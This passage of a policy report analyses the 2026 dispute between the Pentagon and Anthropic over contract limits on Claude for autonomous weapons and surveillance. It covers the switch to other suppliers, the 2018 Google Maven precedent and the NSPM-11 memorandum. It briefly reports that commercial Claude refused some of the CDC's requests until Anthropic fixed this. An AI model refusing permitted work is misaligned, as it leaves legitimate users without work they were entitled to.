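The armed forces seem to have missed out on very little while the limits were in force. Amodei said that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not been a barrier to military adoption. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon's behaviour supports his claim. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits applied, and its records contain no supply chain concern about the company before March 2026.

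The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), updated in April, noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. The reason is probably technical as well as contractual. The largest models run in data centres, so a drone could use one only over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Smaller, specialised software suits most munitions better.

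Claude was far more useful for planning and intelligence, which Anthropic allowed, than for autonomous weapons. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks on the first day of the Iran war. This use would not have broken Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, provided that people decided what to strike.

The limit might have mattered more later. A model in a command centre could one day assign targets to hundreds of drones without a person approving each one, and Anthropic's terms would presumably have ruled that out. The Pentagon may have wanted to keep such options open even if no current project needed them. The surveillance limit is harder to assess because any programme it affected would almost certainly be secret.

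The court record contains a clearer case of a supplier's limits hindering a federal agency, though it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not the Pentagon. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Those limits were part of the model, so they took effect whether or not the user agreed with them, whereas a contract clause works only if the customer obeys it or a court enforces it.

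### What the switch cost

The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude on its classified systems. On 5 March its chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the main targeting and intelligence software, had moved months earlier.

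That was the length of the migration, not a gap in what the forces could do, because the phase-out let them keep using Claude in the meantime. Amodei had also offered to keep the models available for as long as necessary. The main loss was the engineers' time and whatever they would otherwise have built, for which there is no public figure. Contractors were also affected, and several trade associations told the California court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts.

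Part of the cost also came from the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from everything, including work that Anthropic's limits did not affect. The Pentagon had worked under those limits for about two years, and it could have kept the old contract while adding other suppliers. The Pentagon would reply that it couldn't rely on a company that might disapprove of its next operation, and the appeals court accepted that removing Claude entirely was a reasonable way to avoid that risk.

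Michael praised the replacements, saying Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he was defending his own decision, and there are no published comparisons on military tasks. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the lack of AI agents and other tools on those systems. The remark is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

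The switch may have left the Pentagon better protected against the next refusal. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute. A supplier that falls behind or goes bankrupt can cause the same problem as one that refuses.

In April 2026, after the ban, the Pentagon's National Security Agency also reportedly began using Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model known for finding software flaws. Officials seem to have found it easier to do without Anthropic when another company offered a similar product.

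### What the replacements agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This condition seems similar to Anthropic's, but the Pentagon can change some of the rules it depends on. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the condition might not exclude a weapon that passed the senior review.

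In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater". He wrote this during a public fight, about a competitor that had just taken his customer. But he was pointing to a real difference, since Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law and the Pentagon's policy allowed the use.

Less is public about the other contracts. According to Common Dreams, xAI had signed an agreement by late February and Google was reportedly close to one. Both presumably had to accept the "any lawful use" term, since Hegseth had made it compulsory. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

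### Google and Project Maven

Google had a similar but quieter dispute in 2018. It was supplying software to Project Maven, which began as a Pentagon effort to use AI to identify objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and in June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

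The work continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's role by late 2019, according to press reports at the time. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and find targets. No published schedule shows whether the handover delayed the project. Replacing Google's engineers probably took some time, but nine months' notice would have shortened any delay, and whatever delay remained did not stop the project from expanding.

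| | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company refused | To continue one project | To allow two uses of a general model |
| Time to hand over | About nine months | About six months |
| Who took over | Palantir | OpenAI, xAI and others |
| Known loss to the forces | None | None, apart from the work of switching |
| Government's response | Let the contract expire | Banned the company's products and designated it a risk |

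Google's refusal did not last either. It dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and Gemini is now among the models available to the military. Maven had come to depend on Claude, so in 2026 the Pentagon had to replace a supplier in the programme for a second time.

### What the White House has ordered

NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, is partly an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. The memorandum does not name the company, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, said there was "absolutely no question" that it came from that fight, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026).

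Three of its orders matter most for suppliers:

- Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work done as a subcontractor.
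- They must include several companies when they speed up their purchases of advanced models.

Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year for important work and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. Such an exception could cover the National Security Agency's use of Mythos.

It is less clear whether a limit like Anthropic's would break these rules. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. But the White House wrote about a company's ability to "prevent use" of a system, and Anthropic had no such ability once the Pentagon was running the model. A company could argue that a contract clause alone doesn't prevent use. Officials would probably answer that it does if a court can enforce it, and they decide whether to renew the contract.

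The order to buy from several companies may weaken suppliers' limits more than the threat to end contracts does. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of refusing a particular use. The Pentagon then has a 30% chance of going without if it depends on one supplier, but less than a 1% chance if it has four equally good suppliers that decide independently, because all four would have to refuse.

Companies do not decide independently, however. If current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, every supplier has the same reason to refuse. Their staff may also agree with each other. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google. If all the leading companies refused together, the armed forces could go without a capability until someone else built a comparable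 model.

The designation makes companies less likely to refuse together. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they took full effect. A smaller company might not survive such a loss, so it would have good reason never to propose a limit.

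A company can still decline to sell to the Pentagon at all. Once it has sold a model for all lawful uses, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change. The dispute with Anthropic helped prompt the Senate committee's proposal to write the senior review into law, so the company's refusal may have had more effect in Congress than in the armed forces.
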